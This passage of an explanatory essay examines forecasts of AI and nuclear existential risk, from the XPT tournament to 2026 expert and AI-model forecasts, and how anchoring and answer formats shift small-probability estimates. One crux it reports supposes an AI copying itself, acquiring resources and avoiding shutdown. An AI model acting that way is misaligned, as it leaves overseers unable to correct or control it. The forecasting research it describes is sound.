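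The participants may not have been typical either. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the risks weren't real and the experts were wrong. The most worried experts may also have stayed away because the tournament took 50 hours and they had more urgent things to do.

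### Four months of argument

The tournament was supposed to persuade people, but it mostly didn't. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' went from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger put little weight on the change, which might have come from news during those months rather than anyone's arguments.

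Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no one is likely to prove them wrong. They found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people would be about the long run.

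This explanation may be partly right, but the first finding also has a more ordinary one. Someone who thinks the danger comes from AI much more capable than any existing system should give unremarkable forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to excuse, since predicting other people's answers was part of the task.

It also fits the results of reciprocal scoring. The top-scoring 20% of superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, and the top-scoring 20% of AI experts gave it 0.24%. These lower figures deserve extra weight if people who predict other forecasters well also tend to predict events well. Hadshar says there is some evidence of this for short-range forecasts but none yet for long-range ones. The expert figure also comes from just five people.

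Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers. But in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. They seem to have thought that AI was the more neglected danger in 2022, even if it wasn't the more likely catastrophe.

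### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

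| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading) score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Anyone who underestimated the pace of AI in general would have missed all four results, so these aren't independent failures. Still, underestimating AI progress was a serious mistake on the subject that mattered most for their AI forecasts, and forecasters seem to have kept making it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts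 did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

The experts weren't more accurate overall. They also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. People who expect new technology to arrive quickly will tend to be more accurate about AI than about hydrogen.

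Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Members of the public did much worse.

We can't use the results to decide whose p(doom) to trust, because accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk. Karger had expected this, since the people most and least worried about AI had given similar answers to the short-range questions. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

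### If AGI arrives by 2070

The XPT's unconditional forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, since they depend on what people in 2022 thought about the pace of AI. The forecasts that assumed AGI by 2070 are more useful today. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 1%. If their nuclear estimate stayed at 0.074%, extinction from AI would be about 14 times as likely as nuclear extinction, instead of five times.

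Even 1% may be too low for someone who expects AGI soon. The question covered AGI arriving at any time up to 2070. If it arrived in 2065, it would have only 35 years to cause extinction by 2100, compared with 70 if it arrived in 2030. Extending the deadline to 2200 raised the superforecasters' answer to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Apparently, the experts expected most of the danger within a few decades of AGI, while the superforecasters expected it to build up slowly.

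The superforecasters' answers aren't fully consistent. Their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, which suggests at least an even chance of such a system by 2070. If AGI is equally likely by then, the 1% risk they gave assuming AGI by 2070 implies an overall risk of at least 0.5%, more than twice the 0.225% they gave without that assumption. They may have considered AGI much harder to achieve than the abilities on the list. Or being asked to assume AGI may have made them picture it more vividly and so give a higher number.

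The superforecasters expected AI to change the economy less than the AI experts did. They gave a 2–3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the AI experts gave 25%. So although the two groups' dates for advanced AI were only 14 years apart, they had very different ideas of what would happen once it existed.

### The sceptics and the worried

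In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it, to find out why they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had suggested the worried experts. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

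The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the figure Robins used in his 2025 calculation. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't seem to explain why they remained so far apart.

The organisers also asked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the strongest was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so on average they expected the question to raise their estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Resolving it was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

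Evidence could still change some minds. A tenfold increase is large, and the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them far more than theory would, though they didn't expect to see any.

Another crux was whether two major powers would go to war by 2030. The worried group would change their estimates of AI risk a great deal depending on the answer. Karger thinks this is because they expected a war to speed up investment in AI, as the Second World War sped up investment in the atomic bomb. If they are right, we can't simply rank nuclear war and AI doom as separate events, because some of the same crises would make both more likely.

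The groups' starting points explain a lot of the disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The worried group began with what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, the same comparison that gave Freitas-Groff his highest average. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. A commenter on the results objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the worried group's failure to persuade good forecasters is a bad sign for its argument. The objection is fair, but AI has recently changed faster than the sceptics expected, which weakens their assumption of slow change.

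The two groups disagreed partly about timing. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of severe harm over 1,000 years were close partly because many sceptics also thought AI was dangerous, but expected the danger to fall mostly on people born centuries from now.

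### Forecasts from 2026

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about catastrophe, using the same threshold as the XPT. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress was slow up to 2030 and 10% if it was rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

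The Forecasting Research Institute also has the strongest AI models make their own forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast from four models on 10 September, along with the expert panel's figures without any assumption about progress.

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
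| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 9.05% | 24% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

The 2026 surveys asked about all causes together, not nuclear war separately, but their answers still put an upper limit on the nuclear share. If the panel's experts gave 10% for any catastrophe and 5% for one caused by AI, that leaves about 5% for everything else, including nuclear war and pandemics. So they must have thought an AI catastrophe at least about as likely as a nuclear one, whereas the XPT's superforecasters thought it half as likely. For extinction or something close to it, the Metaculus average that Growiec and Prettner report leaves only about two percentage points for all dangers other than AI combined.

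Catastrophes are getting harder to divide by cause. Some of the panel's experts argued that AI would soon be so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. If an AI system misread a radar signal and started a nuclear war, forecasters could reasonably attribute the deaths to either AI or nuclear weapons. A rise in the share they attribute to AI may partly reflect this ambiguity, without any change in the total number of deaths they expect.

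The experts' 5% is also lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI has since advanced faster than nearly all of them predicted. The two groups are different people, so this isn't evidence that experts have become less worried. Superforecasters' estimates have hardly changed. The 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 that Robins took from their latest forecasts is close to the 0.73% from the XPT. They consider smaller disasters much more likely, and gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

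The AI models' forecasts are higher than the panel's, and for an AI catastrophe by 2050 they ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of short-range questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds. A question about a catastrophe in 2100 is very different from a traditional one, so the models' good short-term record, like the superforecasters', may not carry over to it.

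The models are also not a fully independent source. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each one searches the web and reads the results before answering. A search for the probability of an AI catastrophe is likely to turn up Ord's table, the XPT and the expert panel, so agreement between the models and those estimates would be only weak evidence that any of them is right.

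## Experiments on how examples and wording move the estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 912 college graduates from the general public the XPT's extinction questions. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians, so the estimates from a quick online survey seemed similar to those from the XPT's four months of argument.

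The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them ten events with known probabilities. For example, a coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a newborn has a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of becoming US president. People now had to fill in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage.

| Extinction by 2100 | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", ten examples | First divided by second |
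|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The new figures are hard to believe if taken literally. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which gives it roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. The public's new median for extinction from all causes is less than a thousandth of that, and less than a tenth of what Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone would imply over the same period.

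But the first answers may not have been carefully considered either. Karger, who helped run the survey, said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who wanted to be optimistic about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%. Many people probably just believe that extinction from AI is "possible but very unlikely", and look for a number that sounds right on whatever scale they are given.

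The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Among the XPT's superforecasters, who answered in percentages, the ratio was 38%. These are ratios of medians, so they may not describe any one person's view, but they suggest that people have steadier opinions about how dangers compare than about how likely each one is.

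### Examples or answer format?

The follow-up changed the examples and the answer format together, so we can't tell which of them lowered the estimates. It also asked people a question they had already answered, and some may have taken the new examples as a hint that their first answer was too high. A better experiment would randomly assign new participants to four groups:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
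|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Same as the first survey | New |
| Answer as "1 in X" | New | Same as the follow-up |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of the examples, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the format. If the examples alone lowered the median 100-fold and the format alone lowered it 6,000-fold, the two together should lower it 600,000-fold, unless one changes the effect of the other.

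Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about what this experiment would find. One thought the format mattered most, because people mainly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for probabilities between 5% and 95%, such as a party's chance of winning an election. Another expected the examples to matter more and suggested testing the two effects against each other. One group would see tiny probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would answer in the "1 in X" format but see only fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

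Nobody seems to have run either version for extinction, but some evidence suggests that both things matter. When Karger and his colleagues repeated the follow-up without the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have used the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely". In either case, their answers depended on which examples the researchers showed them.

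The closest published test is *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015). A risk ladder is a chart that lists familiar risks in order of likelihood. In three experiments, people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards in different formats, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The format strongly affected their estimates, and seeing a ladder or a few comparison risks did not reduce this effect. The comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events and changed estimates of more common events less. The format and the comparisons therefore both probably contributed to the XPT result, although these experiments were about hazards with known frequencies.

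Research on how people read probabilities also supports the idea that format affects their answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5%" risk as smaller than a "1 in 20" risk. If 1 in 1,000 sounds more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants to express a very small risk as "1 in X" will need a larger X. This explains the direction of the XPT result, but the difference in how people perceive 5% and 1 in 20 is far too small to explain a factor of 600,000.

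Seeing small numbers can also lower people's answers. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range. People who used the buttons gave substantially lower answers. One of the pollsters suggested that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" had made low answers seem more acceptable.

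The overall median in that survey was 11%. A reader doubted that people meant it, since the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a 1 in 9 chance of extinction. The question also covered disempowerment, so their estimate for extinction alone could have been lower. Reading an argument for AI risk made little difference. In the main round, it raised estimates by an average of 1.3 percentage points, and 65% of people didn't change their answer. As a control, some people read that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and they rated this more compelling than most of the real arguments.

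### Would experts and superforecasters shift too?

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying in a personal capacity to readers of its announcement, thought the XPT's forecasters would shift less than the public because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic accepted this but replied that a smaller shift could still be very large. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the estimated probability of AI extinction by 2100 would fall to about 1 in 260,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for the AI experts, and the disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear.

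A shift that large seems unlikely for the superforecasters. Many of them already gave probabilities of one in a million or less when they answered in percentages, so they were not limiting themselves to numbers between 1% and 99%. The AI experts are harder to judge, since few of them gave such small numbers. They may have believed the risk was high, or they may have been choosing from a narrower set of familiar percentages.

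Arbitrary numbers influence even people who know a subject well. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) describes an experiment in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read about a rape case. A computer science student playing the prosecutor asked for either 12 or 34 months in prison. The judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, and law students showed an effect of similar size. Still, eight months is only about a third of the gap between the two demands, and judges know the usual range of sentences, whereas AI experts have no such range for the probability of extinction.

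In his 2024 interview, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the reference probabilities on experts or superforecasters. Nobody seems to have published such a test since, although people still cite the result from the public. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* used it to argue that the institute should be more careful about wording in its newer survey of AI experts. One question in that survey asked which of several scenarios best matched what respondents expected of AI in 2030. A reader replied that if the wording had badly distorted the answers, they should conflict with what the same experts said about AI's abilities elsewhere in the survey. This check is useful but would miss a distortion that affected all the questions in the same way, as a percentage format might.

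### Anchors for nuclear war and causes of death

In their classic anchoring experiment, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65.

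Few people have strong views about the membership of the United Nations, so the psychologist Scott Plous tried the same thing with nuclear war. His *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes several versions of a survey that he gave to more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987. Some were asked whether the chance of a war between the US and the Soviet Union was greater or less than 1%. Others were asked the same question about 90%, or 99% in one version. Both groups then gave their own best estimate, as did a comparison group who hadn't seen either number.

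People who had considered 1% gave lower estimates than the comparison group, and people who had considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. It made no significant difference whether the question was about war happening or not happening. The effect also didn't seem to depend on how much people knew about nuclear issues or how worried they were.

The question "Is AI doom more or less likely than nuclear winter?" is similar to what Plous asked, but it names a danger instead of a percentage. If listeners associate nuclear winter with a particular number, that number may affect their answer when they are next asked for their p(doom). Even rejecting a number can anchor people to it. Plous gives the example of a newspaper columnist who criticised missile defences by writing that stopping 99% of Soviet weapons might not be good enough, which gave readers 99% as an anchor for how well the defences would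 work.

An experiment in Lichtenstein and colleagues' 1978 study of causes of death is even closer to the use of reference points. Participants estimated how many Americans died each year from about 40 causes. As a guide, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another group that electrocution killed 1,000. The first group's estimates were roughly two to five times as high as the second group's.

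Both figures were true, and a person who knew the number of deaths from every cause would have given the same answers in either group. The participants instead seem to have had a fairly consistent sense of which causes were more common, and to have used the figure they heard to turn that sense into numbers. Switching the figure changed the results severalfold, even though the two examples were only a factor of 50 apart. The examples in the XPT follow-up ranged over a factor of at least 5 million.

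### How anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate, but stop too soon. People might stop at the first value that seems acceptable. Someone with no firm view on AI doom might find anything between 5% and one in 10 million acceptable, so their answer would depend almost entirely on which end they started from.

People may also take an anchor as a hint. In normal conversation, people mention numbers because they are relevant, so someone shown ten probabilities chosen by researchers can reasonably guess that the right answer is somewhere among them. This would explain why several people in Karger's survey chose the lowest example. But it can't explain every case, because anchors affect estimates even when people know the numbers were chosen at random, or when the numbers are absurd. In one study, people gave higher estimates of Mahatma Gandhi's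 age after considering whether it was above or below 140.

A simpler explanation of anchoring is that the number stays in people's minds. In one experiment, people copied out five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579. They then gave higher estimates of how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years than people who had copied out words. Mussweiler and colleagues doubt that this explains most anchoring, since the effect can last a week, during which people see many other numbers. The effect also depends on what the number measures. Considering a number as the height of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate affects people's estimates of its height more than their estimates of its width.

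Mussweiler and Strack's explanation, which they call selective accessibility, is that an anchor changes which facts people think of. To decide whether Germany's average temperature is above or below 20°C, people consider whether it could be 20°C, and this brings summer days to mind. If the question mentions 5°C, they think of winter. They then base their estimate on what they have just remembered.

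If this is right, a reference point can influence people's reasons as well as their final number. Someone asked whether AI doom is more likely than a coin landing tails might think of ways an AI could kill everyone, while someone asked to compare it with death by lightning might think of reasons why nothing will happen. Either could then argue sincerely for their estimate without realising that the comparison had affected which arguments came to mind. Plous describes a study of estate agents that shows how easily people can miss such an influence. A house's listing price clearly affected the agents' valuations, but only one in ten mentioned it among their top three considerations.

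### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to the group's *FAQ*, the 2024 results were still to come in October 2025, so the newest survey covered here is the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The group asks similar questions in different ways and randomly assigns researchers to the different versions.

Wording has affected the answers from the beginning. As *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains, the 2016 survey asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Someone who gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years should also answer "25 years from now" when asked when the chance will reach 50%. Yet the two kinds of question gave different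 results for every prediction in the survey. The analysts averaged the two, which is sensible if neither wording is better, but the average doesn't tell us which answer was closer to what the researchers believed.

Forecasts in 2023 differed much more between questions about tasks and questions about jobs. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for the full automation of every occupation until 2116. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks and both questions were about what would be possible, regardless of whether employers chose to replace anyone. The 69-year gap could change whether someone expects the danger from advanced AI to come in their own lifetime.

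The answers about extinction varied much less. Each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% for two versions and 10% for the one that specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause. This is only one way AI could lead to extinction, so it should be no more likely than extinction from AI in general. But people usually answer in round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. All the researchers also answered a broader question about extremely bad outcomes, for which the median was again 5%.

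AI Impacts considers the 5% result robust because it hardly depends on which version of the question people saw. That is a fair conclusion about these wordings, but they all asked for percentages, so comparing them can't show how asking for "1 in X" would have changed the answers. The FAQ raises the concern that researchers might say 5% when they mean something like 0.01% or less. One critic argued that we should expect this from people who rarely deal with tiny probabilities, and that they will find it hard to abandon a figure such as 5% once they have given it.

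In another of the group's checks, researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not arise because people already worried about AI were more willing to take part. But it is also what we would see if 5% were simply the number people choose for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The survey took about 15 minutes, so most participants had little time to work out a more careful estimate.

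Some critics object to the subject of the questions more than to their format. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it. He thought many of the questions took the existential risk perspective for granted. Asking about extinction may well make it seem more likely, but AI Impacts notes that half the participants answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. It's also hard to see how anyone could learn what researchers think about extinction without asking them.

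### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

Showing people examples is the remedy with the most evidence. Examples from across the scale should at least help people notice that 1% and one in a million are very different. Karger demonstrated this during his interview by asking the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of around 1 in 50,000.

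So examples don't always push estimates down. But Rodriguez could use the lightning figure only because of background knowledge, such as that many people are allergic to stings. The odds of death by lightning don't give us similar knowledge about AI. The 2015 experiments also found no evidence that comparison risks made people's numerical estimates agree better with their ratings on other scales. Examples may therefore improve people's use of numbers without improving their judgement of the danger.

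Asking for an estimate in two formats is easy and can expose errors, since a person who answers both "2%" and "1 in 30 million" can see that something is wrong. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting important figures in more than one format, but warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different values of x because people find such comparisons confusing. This advice is for communicating known risks, and nobody seems to have tested whether asking for two formats gives better estimates of extinction risk.

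A common denominator, such as "x in 100,000", avoids that confusion but can be hard to imagine. In the research behind *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), doctors estimated probabilities for patients with cancer of the oesophagus, which is uncommon in the Netherlands. They found it difficult or even impossible to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics. Marking probabilities on a plain line from 0 to 1 was no better, because the line gave them very little guidance and they seemed to space their marks to look neat.

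In pairwise comparison, people judge which of two events is more likely without giving a number. The method relies on people's rankings, which seem steadier than their estimates. A researcher could ask whether AI extinction by 2100 is more likely than a 1 in 100 event, then a 1 in 10,000 event, and so on, until the answer changes. To check for anchoring, half the participants could start with the least likely event. But comparisons can't correct a false belief about which danger is greater, such as the belief that tornadoes kill more Americans than asthma.

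A logarithmic answer scale puts 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 as far apart as 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. The main problem is choosing its endpoints, because people who are unsure may pick an answer near the midpoint, just as they might pick one near 50% on an ordinary scale. On a scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion, the midpoint is 1 in 100,000. Nobody appears to have tested such a scale for AI doom.

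Logarithms can also help with scoring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that the usual Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it one in a million. In their version of the Brier score, where 2 is the worst possible result, the forecasters get 1.96 and 2.00. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so they get −4.6 and −13.8. The larger gap gives people a much stronger reason to think about whether they mean 1% or one in a million. Nobody could be scored after human extinction, so the logarithmic score would have to be used for training on other rare events.

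Karger and colleagues also suggest splitting a very unlikely event into steps. Four steps with a 10% chance each give 1 in 10,000, and forecasters never have to judge a number below 10%. This should make the answer format matter less, but it introduces the problems with long chains that affect Carlsmith's estimate and others like it. They also propose asking forecasters for the death toll that they think has a 1% chance of being exceeded, rather than the chance that a disaster kills at least a billion people.

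Some evidence suggests that changing the task in this way can help. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled what information people saw, so the researchers knew the right answers. People were more accurate when they drew the whole distribution with a graphical tool than when they stated figures such as the average directly. However, they were estimating ordinary quantities they had just seen, which is much easier than estimating the chance of an event with no precedent.

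Warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to work, even when they are told the direction of the bias, and neither does offering a prize for accuracy. Plous suggests that the most effective approach may be to consider an equally extreme anchor in the opposite direction. Someone who has just heard that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid strike could ask themselves what they would have estimated after hearing that it was more likely than a coin landing tails.

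Karger and Pavel Atanasov have been working on a more direct way to choose between these methods. They ask people about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and see which kind of question gives the most accurate answers. In the 2024 interview, Karger said that some methods were doing better than others among the first few hundred participants, but that this might not hold up. Even if one method clearly did best, it would have been tested only on events that have happened many times. Karger suggested moving gradually towards harder cases, such as the chance of a person dying from lightning 50 years from now. Past frequencies still help there, but changes in technology might make them less reliable.
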